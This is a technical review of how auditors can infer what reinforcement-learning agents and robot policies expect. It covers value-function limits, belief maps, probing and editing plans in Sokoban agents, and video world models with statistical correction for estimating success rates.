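Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that it is impossible in general to recover the expected states from a value function. Their counterexample is a small decision tree in which the agent goes up or down at one fork, then up or down at a second. It earns 2 for repeating its first move and 1 for switching direction. There is no discounting or randomness.

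The best possible return is therefore 2 whichever way the agent goes first. An agent that will go up twice and an agent that will go down twice both have a value of 2 at the start, so that value doesn't show which states either will visit. A full table of values for every state and action would show that the agent repeats its first move, but the two options for the first move would still be tied. Yau and colleagues state the theorem for any environment with more than one optimal policy. They add that it rules out predicting an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar values.

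The proof relies on an exact tie. If going up twice earned 2.01, the table would show that the agent goes up, and anyone who knew the layout of the tree could work out the rest. Ties occur in practice, at least in simple environments. Yau and colleagues found one in a simulated taxi, whose two highest-rated actions led to different but equally good routes.

Even when two actions have different values, those values may not show what rewards the agent expects. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The drone will go down because that value is higher, but neither number shows whether the reward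 comes all at once or in four parts. Each value is a weighted sum over many possible future states, and different rewards can add up to the same value.

### Simulating the agent answers a different question

An outsider who has the policy and a simulator can run the agent and watch what it does. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain an agent's decisions, generates future trajectories this way. The method requires a simulation model, which may not exist for a real-world task, but the agent doesn't have to be retrained.

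The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what the values alone reveal. But a simulation shows what will happen when the policy acts, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues list several reasons for a mismatch, including biased learning methods, unrepresentative training data and an environment that has changed since training. Suppose the courier avoids a safe road because the few trips on it in the training data all ended in a flood. A simulation would show the van taking another road, and forcing it onto the avoided road would show it arriving safely, but neither test would reveal that the agent expects a flood.

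Behaviour can reveal more when an agent is able to pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal as an input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals. They assume that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They then prove that the agent's choices determine the probability *P* of any transition in the environment to within

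$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, an examiner might ask the courier to attempt the same drive 50 times, aiming for either at most 44 successes or more than 44, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent chooses the more likely result, and repeating the question with other thresholds narrows down the success rate. If the true rate is 90%, *n* is 51 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.06. This limit rises only to 0.085 for an agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one.

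Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

An agent trained for a single reward can't answer such a range of questions, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem about values. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals give no information about the transition probabilities. Their main result recovers the environment's true probabilities because it assumes the agent is competent in that environment. An auditor looking for a mistaken expectation can't assume this. The same method would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model, but the auditor would then have to justify assuming that it does.

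### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues propose recording the expected states during training. For every state and action, their belief map *H* stores the expected discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair. They add it to standard methods such as Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest-rated action in the next state. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, the same experience updates the map:

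$$H(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow H(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}+\gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*)-H(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of each update, and *a\** is the highest-rated action in the next state. The table $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ has a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The rule counts the current visit and adds the discounted visits that the map already predicts from the next state. The value update has the same form, with the reward in place of $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$.

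If every entry starts at zero, the map and the values always agree. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the learned value:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}H(s,a)[s',a']\;R(s',a')$$

The proof is by induction. Both sides are zero at the start. If they are equal before an update, they remain equal afterwards, because the update moves both by the same fraction towards equal targets. The reward must be a fixed function of the state and action.

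A belief map would show the intermediate predictions missing from the courier's value estimate. At dispatch, the map might contain 0.95 expected visits to "parcel loaded", 0.855 to "at the door" and 0.684 to "delivered". Only delivery earns a reward, so the value is 0.684. The engineers could divide 0.855 by 0.95 to get a predicted 90% success rate for the drive, then compare it with the logs without running a rollout. The division works because each stage happens at most once. When an agent can return to a state, its entry includes repeat visits and is no longer a probability.

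The map and the value can agree and both be wrong. If the agent learned from misleading data, both contain the same mistake, which is why the map is useful for diagnosis. But the agent acts on its values, which don't depend on the map, so correcting the map's entry for the drive would leave the value unchanged.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, also stores expected discounted visits to future states. An agent can compute values by multiplying these visits by the rewards. When a reward changes, the agent can recompute the values for its current policy without relearning where that policy leads. In an agent built this way, correcting an expected visit would also correct the value.

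### The blackjack agent that expected to go bust

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible and loses by going over it, or "going bust". They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded games, then compared the two agents' maps for drawing a card on a hand of 7 when the dealer showed a 5.

The poorly trained agent's belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. One card can't take a hand of 7 past 21, so the agent must have expected to go bust on later cards. A low value for drawing alone would also have fit other explanations, such as the agent expecting the dealer to win with a better hand.

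A belief map can differ from a simulation without being wrong. In the cart-and-pole task, the agent's map was more spread out than the simulated trajectory. The environment is deterministic, so a simulation from the same starting state always gives the same result. But the agent received each measurement only as a coarse range and couldn't distinguish between starting states that lead to different futures, so its uncertainty was reasonable.

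The maps grow quickly with the size of the environment. The coarse version of the cart and pole has 162 states and two actions, so it has 324 values but 104,976 map entries. Larger environments require a neural network to approximate the map. Such networks start with random outputs, so the first step of the proof fails and the map may disagree with the values. Yau and colleagues warn that this could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. According to Towers and colleagues, nobody had shown by 2024 that this kind of decomposition works in complex environments.

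Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a short list of human concepts instead of every state. A chess program's map could then show that a move is likely to lead to a pinned knight. The auditor would learn only about consequences on the list.

### Recovering when things happen

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show their order. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover the timing by learning a separate estimate for each horizon. Let $Q_h$ be the expected discounted number of times an event happens in the first *h* steps. The probability that it happens exactly *h* steps from now is then

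$$p_h=\frac{Q_{h+1}-Q_h}{\gamma^h}$$

The training target for each horizon uses the estimate for the next shorter horizon at the next state, so the method needs no world model or rollouts. Errors can still pass from shorter horizons to longer ones.

They tried it on a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi picking up its passenger after four or five steps and dropping them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, the taxi would probably refuel first and reach the passenger at step 18 or later. Comparing the two sets of predictions shows that the agent had learned a threshold between 9 and 10 units.

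The environment was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true probabilities. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, but some individual errors were large. For the probability of a drop-off, the largest error, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.12 for actions the policy would choose and 0.44 for other actions. The largest errors were higher for other actions in five of the six event types. He et al. found a similar weakness in MuZero's model.

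Towers and colleagues build the timing of rewards into the value head. Their network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next *N* steps, plus the total expected after that. The value is the sum of these outputs, so changing any one of them changes the value. For the drone, the outputs are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up.

This worked in Atari games with little loss of performance. But to save training time, the researchers trained a new network to imitate an existing agent's policy, using that agent's recorded experience. The outputs therefore describe what the new agent expects, which may differ from what the original expected. They also show when a reward should arrive, but not which event will produce it.

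### Predicting an agent's next moves

An auditor may want to know what an agent is about to do, regardless of what it expects to gain. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two ways to predict this. One uses the agent's inner state, meaning the computations behind its current action, and the other simulates the agent in a learned world model.

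They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained four kinds of agent:

- **MuZero** searches a learned model before each move. The predictor received the rollout that the search had visited most.
- **Thinker** learns how to use its world model as well as how to act. The predictor received all its rollouts.
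- **DRC** has no world model, but its network processes each position several times before a move, and it plays better with extra processing time. The predictor received its internal memory.
- **IMPALA** is an ordinary model-free agent that shows no sign of planning. The predictor received the output of one of its late layers.

Unlike the original MuZero, the agent in this experiment had a world model that the researchers also trained to predict the whole board. This made its rollouts readable.

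The predictor had to name the agent's next five actions, and a single mistake counted as failure. For MuZero, it succeeded 40% of the time when given only the current board and action, and 87% of the time when given MuZero's plan, even though MuZero searches again before every move and can change its plan. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

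The predictor also had to forecast whether the agent would stand on a certain blue tile within five steps. The tile had no effect on the game. Plans from MuZero and Thinker helped with this too, but the inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues suggest that those agents' networks ignored the tile because it didn't affect the reward. Developers can still train a world model to predict events that don't affect the reward, such as the blocked ambulance in the courier example.

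Simulation gave the best predictions. The researchers ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned world model and gave the result to the predictor, which then predicted these two agents better than it predicted MuZero and Thinker from their plans. The world model was almost perfect, so the agents behaved nearly the same in it as in the real game.

### When the world model gets worse

Chung and colleagues then made the world model inaccurate in three ways. They made its network much smaller, and it then predicted that a box could pass through a wall. They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which a deterministic model can't predict. They also displayed the player up to one square away from its true position.

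Action predictions generally lost less accuracy with plans than with simulations. MuZero and Thinker choose their moves by planning in the faulty model, so a plan can predict the next move well even when it is wrong about the result. A simulated agent receives boards unlike any in its training and may react in ways it never would in the real game. For the blue tile, neither approach was consistently more robust.

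The researchers read plans from one pair of agents and simulated the other pair, so some of the difference may come from the agents rather than the methods. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should treat a plan as two separate predictions, one about what the agent will do and one about what will happen as a result. If the courier's plan includes turning into a narrow street, the van will probably turn there, but the prediction that it will get through is only as reliable as the agent's world model.

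### Finding plans in an agent without a world model

The moderate benefit from DRC's inner state could mean that the network contains plans, or just that it describes the current board in a form that makes prediction easier. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a DRC agent trained for ten times as long as the one in the earlier study.

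The agent's internal memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off a given square later in the episode, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square.

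Bush and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for perfect predictions. For box pushes, the probe of the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 across the four directions. A probe given only the square's contents on the board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the probes also covered the neighbouring squares, the second-layer probe scored about 0.93 and the board probe about 0.41. The network had therefore computed much more about the future than a simple probe could compute from the board.

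The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the first predicted path took a box by the shortest route through a corridor, which would have blocked it. After a few more rounds of processing, the network had replaced this path with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait. Many plans still contained mistakes, especially about the agent's movements between pushes.

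### Changing behaviour by editing a plan

As with MuZero's decoded states, a readable plan may not be one the agent uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally chose the short option.

A probe has a direction in the network's activations for each answer it can give. The researchers added the direction for "never" at the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made similar edits with random directions of about the same size.

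| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits also worked sometimes, and their success varied widely between sets of directions, but the probe directions were much more effective on average in every layer. After an edit, the decoded plan usually showed the new route, which suggests that the agent had changed its plan rather than merely reacted to a disturbance.

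Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 puzzles, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent needed later. Without time to wait, the agent solved none of them. Some edits made the network represent a step into the corridor or a push that kept it clear, and the agent then solved puzzles it would otherwise have failed.

### Whether the value uses the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of another DRC agent without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square indicates a future move through that square, usually in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

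The researchers also compared editing these channels with editing along probe directions, measuring how often each made the agent take a different move that the researchers had chosen. For the agent's own path, editing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. For box pushes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes had also picked up channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't influence the agent's moves.

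One of their puzzles resembles Yau and colleagues' decision tree because a box can reach its target by two equally good routes. At first, both routes were active in the channels, but within a couple of steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. An outsider with access to the network could therefore see a choice that could not be read from the value at the start.

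DRC outputs only an action and a value, and its developers never trained it to predict a future board, yet it contains a readable plan. This is an important point in favor of value heads. The theorem about values still holds, but it doesn't limit what an auditor can learn from the rest of the network.

It is less clear whether the value estimate depends on the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that the value head counts the active squares in the path channels, which would make sense because the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. Both groups' editing experiments measured the agent's behaviour, but testing this conjecture would require lengthening a planned route and checking whether the value estimate falls. If it doesn't, an auditor could use the plan to predict the agent's moves but not to explain its estimate of the outcome.

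Sokoban also makes plans unusually easy to find, because the network's memory matches the board square by square and the researchers could guess in advance which facts a plan would contain. Similar work on language models has given less clear results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence, with F1 scores close to 0.6 for two of the models. But the features the probes found did not appear to have the causal effect on the later word that the paper requires of a plan, so the researchers concluded that planning was unlikely in this case. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about the future can be present simply because it helps a model with its current prediction.

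Most of these probes test for the agent's own future actions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also tests for a driving agent's predictions about the vehicles around it. An auditor would need both, because a planned turn is safe only if the agent is right about where the other cars will be.

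## Robots: predicting success from generated video

Some world models for robots predict the future as video, and developers have begun using them to estimate how often a policy will succeed on hardware. An auditor needs a decoder to read MuZero's latent states and a probe to read a Sokoban agent's plans. Anyone can follow the steps of a video rollout by watching it, but it is harder to find out whether those steps are right.

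### From a first frame to a success rate

The method starts with a camera image of a real scene, such as a table with a banana and a bowl. Given the image and an instruction, the policy outputs the robot's next movements, often about a second's worth. An action-conditioned video model, which is a video generator that takes robot movements as input, then generates what the cameras would see. The rollout continues from the last generated frame. A person or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The share of successful videos is a rollout estimate of the policy's value, and the judge serves as the reward model.

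Many tests feed the video model the recorded movements from a real episode, without running the policy, and compare the generated outcome with the real one. Replay isolates the video model's errors, because the generated robot and the real one should move identically. But the real robot was reacting to real events, so its movements contain hints about the outcome. A gripper that goes back for a second try probably missed the first time. Replay also requires a trial that has already been run, so success in replay doesn't prove that the model can forecast a new policy's results. In one respect replay is harder than running the policy, because recorded movements can't react to what the model predicts. On the cart and pole, a policy that reacted to predicted states kept the rollout close to reality.

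### Eight policies in a video simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) checked the method against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The team, at Google DeepMind, further trained Veo 2, a general-purpose video generator, on recordings of robots. The model generates four camera views together (from above, from the side and from each wrist) because a single view often misses part of the scene.

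The researchers tested eight versions of a policy for a robot with two arms. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had typing errors or were written in another language. The policy ran in the loop for 8 seconds per episode, and people scored each video as a success or a failure.

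The generated videos ranked the eight policies accurately, and the predicted success rates rose roughly linearly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so they couldn't show whether the best policy was ready to deploy.

### Measuring mistakes in a ranking

The study measures ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy *i* and $\hat R_i$ the predicted one. A pair of policies is a violation if the predictions put them in the wrong order, and its size is the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages over all *n* policies:

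$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, three courier policies deliver 80%, 70% and 50% of parcels, and their estimated rates are 60%, 65% and 30%. The estimates rank the second policy above the first, although the first policy's real rate is 0.10 higher. The largest violations for the three policies are therefore 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and their mean, the MMRV, is about 0.067.

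Swapping two nearly equal policies raises the MMRV only slightly, so the measure suits a developer who only wants to avoid choosing a much worse policy. The MMRV can't exceed the real gap between the best and worst policies, so a low value is weaker evidence of good ranking when all the policies perform alike. Like rank correlation, it doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

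### Scenes that nobody has built

A video model can start from an edited photograph, so developers can test a policy in a scene they haven't built yet. The Gemini Robotics Team used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or add an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo generated the other three camera views. The team then built real copies of the edited scenes to check the predictions.

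For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the videos predicted that the toys would affect success least, the background more, and the unfamiliar object most. Real trials broadly confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The predicted rates were again too low. All five policies the team compared on unfamiliar objects did badly, which made them hard to tell apart.

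The videos also suggested why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, and many of the failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern. A value head might have predicted the same drop in success, but its output would not have shown that the robot was going for the wrong object. With the videos, developers can work on that specific problem, for instance by collecting more data with unfamiliar objects.

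The team used the same method to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated test scenes and used a language model to keep only those with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the danger depended on both the image and the words. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block it had been told to grab quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. When the researchers recreated the scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. These examples show that generated video can reveal real hazards, but they don't measure how many it misses, so a set of harmless videos is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

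### Comparing each attempt with the real one

A success rate averaged over many videos can be useful even though individual videos may be wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models attempt by attempt. The researchers recorded 335 episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, using two kinds of robot and human hands. The episodes that people performed or controlled lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts, of which about 40% failed. The researchers gave each model the first frame and the recorded movements, then compared the generated video with the recording.

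Their measure of physical correctness asks whether each attempt ends in the right state:

1. Annotators divide the real episode into attempts and mark the last frame of each.
2. A vision-language model writes statements that are true of that frame, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper".
3. A vision-language model checks whether each statement also holds in the matching frame of the generated video.
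4. The score is the share of statements that hold, averaged over attempts and then over episodes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

A video that shows the gripper lifting the fruit loses points if the real gripper missed it, however realistic the video looks. The researchers found such false grasps, and also found that physical correctness fell as the videos got longer. The table gives the scores for people controlling the AgiBot G2 robot.

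| Video model | First 30 seconds | Full episode |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 |

The full-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so the later parts must have scored lower than the full episode. If the attempts were spread evenly over two minutes, Cosmos 3 scored about 27 over the last 90 seconds and GE-Sim 2.0 about 56. By comparison, a video that showed every attempt succeeding would get the result right about 60% of the time. This comparison is rough because a statement can also specify which object the gripper holds or describe several drawers at once.

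GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage on this robot, since its developers had first trained it on an earlier AgiBot model. WorldOracle and GE-Sim 2.0 share at least two authors. Cosmos 3 and GE-Sim 2.0 both scored 67.8 on this robot, but on the second robot, YAM, Cosmos 3 scored 62.9 and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 49.4. A model's score on one robot is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

The models predicted the robot's arm much better than the objects it touched. On a separate measure of position, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects in the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot robot. In one video, the arm followed the real motion closely, but the drawer the real robot had closed stayed open. The arm is easier to predict because the input specifies its movements, while the model has to predict how the objects respond. An auditor who judged these videos by the arm's motion could therefore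 miss errors in the objects.

### Right averages from wrong predictions

The Veo study's accurate rankings are compatible with frequent errors in individual videos. To see why, let *s* be a policy's real success rate. Suppose the video model turns a share *a* of the real failures into successes, and a share *b* of the real successes into failures. The predicted success rate is then

$$\hat s=(1-b)\,s+a\,(1-s)=a+(1-a-b)\,s$$

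If *a* and *b* are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the predicted rate rises linearly with the real one. Apart from chance variation, the ranking is then correct and the correlation is perfect.

For example, suppose three policies have actual success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the model turns 30% of failures into successes while getting every success right. The predicted rates are then 44%, 65% and 86%. The MMRV is 0, but in 100 videos of the weakest policy, 24 of the 44 successes are false, which is more than half. The model overestimates the weakest policy most because that policy has the most failures to turn into successes.

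The predicted success rate can be exactly right even when many individual videos are wrong. If the real success rate is 50%, and the videos show 30% of successes as failures and 30% of failures as successes, the predicted rate is also 50%, although 30 of every 100 videos show the wrong outcome.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 240 sets of movements from four policies through their video model, covering three tasks at two levels of difficulty. A conventional simulator supplied the true outcomes. Across the 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy, the average bias in the predicted success rate was only 0.42 percentage points, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled. The average absolute error was 7.08 points. With ten episodes per combination, those figures correspond to a total of nine successes too many in some combinations and eight too few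 in others. More errors may have cancelled within a combination.

Rankings can go wrong when the video model's error rate differs between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and fails by picking up the wrong object, which the model shows correctly in 95% of cases. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time and fails by narrowly missing the right object, and the model shows 40% of those misses as successful grasps. If the model shows every real success correctly, it predicts 62% for A and 70% for B. A developer relying on these predictions would choose B, the worse policy, and its videos would look convincing. Versions of one policy, like those in the Veo study, probably fail in more similar ways than policies from different developers do, so the study's accurate ranking may not carry over to a more varied group.

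### Which way the estimates err

If every video model erred in the same direction, developers could allow for it. The evidence points both ways.

In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded movements from five tasks, including stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans, in episodes of up to 40 seconds, and people judged the videos. As in the Veo study, estimates of success tended to be too low, both from WEAVER and from an older model, Ctrl-World, when the models had been trained only on a large public collection of robot recordings. Training WEAVER on 50 further episodes per task from the researchers' own robot raised the correlation with real success rates to 0.87. Only this version showed beans scattering across the table when the robot spilled them.

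By contrast, *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) reports success estimates that were too high. The researchers ran three policies in the loop on three tasks, including putting a banana in a box, and gave partial credit for reaching, grasping and lifting. The tasks were generally easier in generated video than in reality, both in Ctrl-World and in their improved version of it.

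Ctrl-World's predictions were therefore wrong in opposite directions in two laboratories. The tasks, policies and scoring all differed, and only Bardhan and colleagues had the policy react to the generated frames. Chance may also partly explain either result, since they used just five real runs for each task and policy, so a single run could shift an average by up to 20 points. Still, correcting for the bias measured in one set-up could make estimates worse in another.

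The improved version trains the model on its own rollouts, much as Talvitie proposed for simpler models, to reduce the drift that can turn a bowl into a shapeless blob within seconds. This lowered the MMRV from 0.053 to 0.006, but the model still overestimated success rates even though its pictures were sharper and more stable.

### Where false successes come from

Robot recordings contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of a gripper closing without picking up the object. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the baseline model overestimated success most clearly for policies that often failed, because its generated videos showed the robot completing tasks after missed grasps. Its average absolute error was 12.92 points.

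*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several video models on 100 successful runs from a public collection and 100 failed runs. The researchers used a separate network to infer the robot's movements from each generated video, then compared them with the movements the model had been given. For OSCAR, one of the better models, the error was 0.445 on the successful runs and 0.712 on the failed ones. The researchers attribute such gaps to training data dominated by successes. Unfamiliar surroundings may also have contributed, because the failed runs came from a different source.

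The task instruction can also cause false successes. Tu and colleagues found that when the text described the task, the video followed the text instead of the robot's movements. A model given "put the cup in the box" may show the cup going into the box even if the gripper isn't holding it. They therefore gave their model the same sentence every time, which said only that a robot performs a manipulation task. The video model can predict the consequences of the robot's movements without a description of the task, which only the policy needs.

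Both groups also trained their models on failures without recording new ones. They altered the movements from successful demonstrations, for example by shifting the gripper's position so that it might miss. The model generated several videos of the result, a judge scored them, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones. There was no real video to compare them with, so the judge looked for impossible events, such as an object rising even though the gripper had missed it. In Li and colleagues' test on 160 altered sets of movements, human raters found faulty interactions in 48.1% of videos before this training and 6.3% after.

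This kind of training can only remove errors that the judge can detect. Suppose the gripper misses a cup by a few millimetres, but the video places the cup slightly closer and shows a clean grasp. Nothing in the video looks impossible, so neither the judge nor an auditor watching it could detect the error without comparing it with the real attempt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reward plausible but incorrect videos when the camera's view is limited.

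### Errors by the judge

The judge also makes errors, which affect the estimate in the same way as the video model's. If the videos are perfect but the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time gets an estimate of 26%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 74%. The policies are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48.

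Developers want automatic judges because people can't watch every video. Li and colleagues trained one to recognise faults and tested it on 4,893 clips that people had labelled. Its accuracy was 83.1% for faulty interactions between robot and object and 96.7% for faults in the robot itself. But faults in the robot are rare, so a judge that never reported one could also have scored well. When faulty and fault-free clips were given equal weight, accuracy was only 69.4%.

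Duan and colleagues checked their judge by running it on the real frames, and it accepted every statement about them. All of those statements were true, so a judge that always answered yes would also have passed. In a more informative test, the researchers took 40 events and replaced the final frame with the one from the end of the previous attempt, when the new statement was not yet true. The score should have fallen by 100%, but it fell by 67.9% on average, so the judge seems to have accepted around a third of the false statements.

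In videos of human hands, one model's picture quality around the hands and objects fell from 20.5 to 8.1 out of 100 over the full episodes, but its physical correctness score stayed at about 56. Duan and colleagues take this to mean that the model preserves the coarse outcome even when the details decay. A lenient judge might also explain the result. Human scores for the same frames would help distinguish the two explanations.

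Tu and colleagues made the most accurate predictions of success rates among these studies with an automatic judge. They replayed the movements that six policies had made in 90 real sessions each, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The predicted success rates differed from the real rates in the same sessions by an average of 2.41 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. This means that the policies' success counts were off by a total of 13 over 540 sessions. The number of sessions with the wrong verdict could be higher, because false and missed successes cancel within each policy. GPT-5's errors may also have offset errors in the videos. Publishing a table of real and predicted outcomes for every session, with human verdicts on the same videos, would show whether either kind of error was hidden.

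### Correcting the estimate with real trials

Developers can correct a biased simulator by running some of the same episodes on a real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to this problem. The developers simulate a large number of episodes, *N*, and run a smaller number, *n*, both in simulation and in reality. The corrected success rate is

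$$\hat s_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-\hat y_j\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the simulated result of an episode and $y$ is the real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first average is the simulator's estimate, and the second is its measured bias with the sign reversed.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 600 of 1,000 generated videos. The developers then run 50 further episodes both in generated video and on the robot. The videos show 30 successes, but the robot achieves 26. The videos therefore overstate the success rate by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 8% = 52%.

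The more often the videos match the robot's results in individual episodes, the more the developers can trust the 52%. The margins in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| What happened in the 50 paired episodes | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 false successes, no missed successes | 52% | ±8 points |
| 12 false successes, 8 missed successes | 52% | ±18 points |
| Real results alone, ignoring the videos | 52% | ±14 points |

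With only four disagreements, the videos save a lot of hardware time, because the developers would need about 146 real trials to get the same margin without them. With 20 disagreements, the average bias is exactly the same, but the correction gives a wider margin than the real trials alone, so the developers would do better to give the videos less weight or ignore them. This is a practical reason to measure agreement on each attempt, as WorldOracle does, and not only the ranking of policies.

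Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator instead of a video model and calculated confidence intervals that remain valid with few trials. Their method needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials for a given margin of error, a useful but modest gain.

The real trials have to be a random sample of the episodes that the developers care about. If they run only easy scenes on the robot, they measure the bias only for easy scenes. They may be able to run real trials of dangerous scenes only with props. The correction applies to the average, so developers can't use it to identify which of the 600 successful videos wrongly show success.

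### Testing a success predictor on the same trials

The same correction works for any prediction about an individual trial, including a value head's estimate of the probability of success. The developers would replace each simulated result $\hat y$ with that probability and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. A value head that predicted individual outcomes better than generated video would need fewer real trials for the same margin of error, but it would produce no video that people could watch to see why it expected success or failure.

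WEAVER has the parts needed for such a comparison. It generates video, and it also has a reward head that scores predicted latent states and a bootstrapped value head that estimates what happens afterwards. Jain and colleagues used the two heads together to choose between four possible next movements, which raised the robot's average success rate by about 14 points. However, they checked the reward head's accuracy against Robometer, the separate reward model that had supplied its training labels. Agreement with Robometer shows that the head learned to reproduce Robometer's scores, which the researchers describe as noisy, but not how well it predicts real success.

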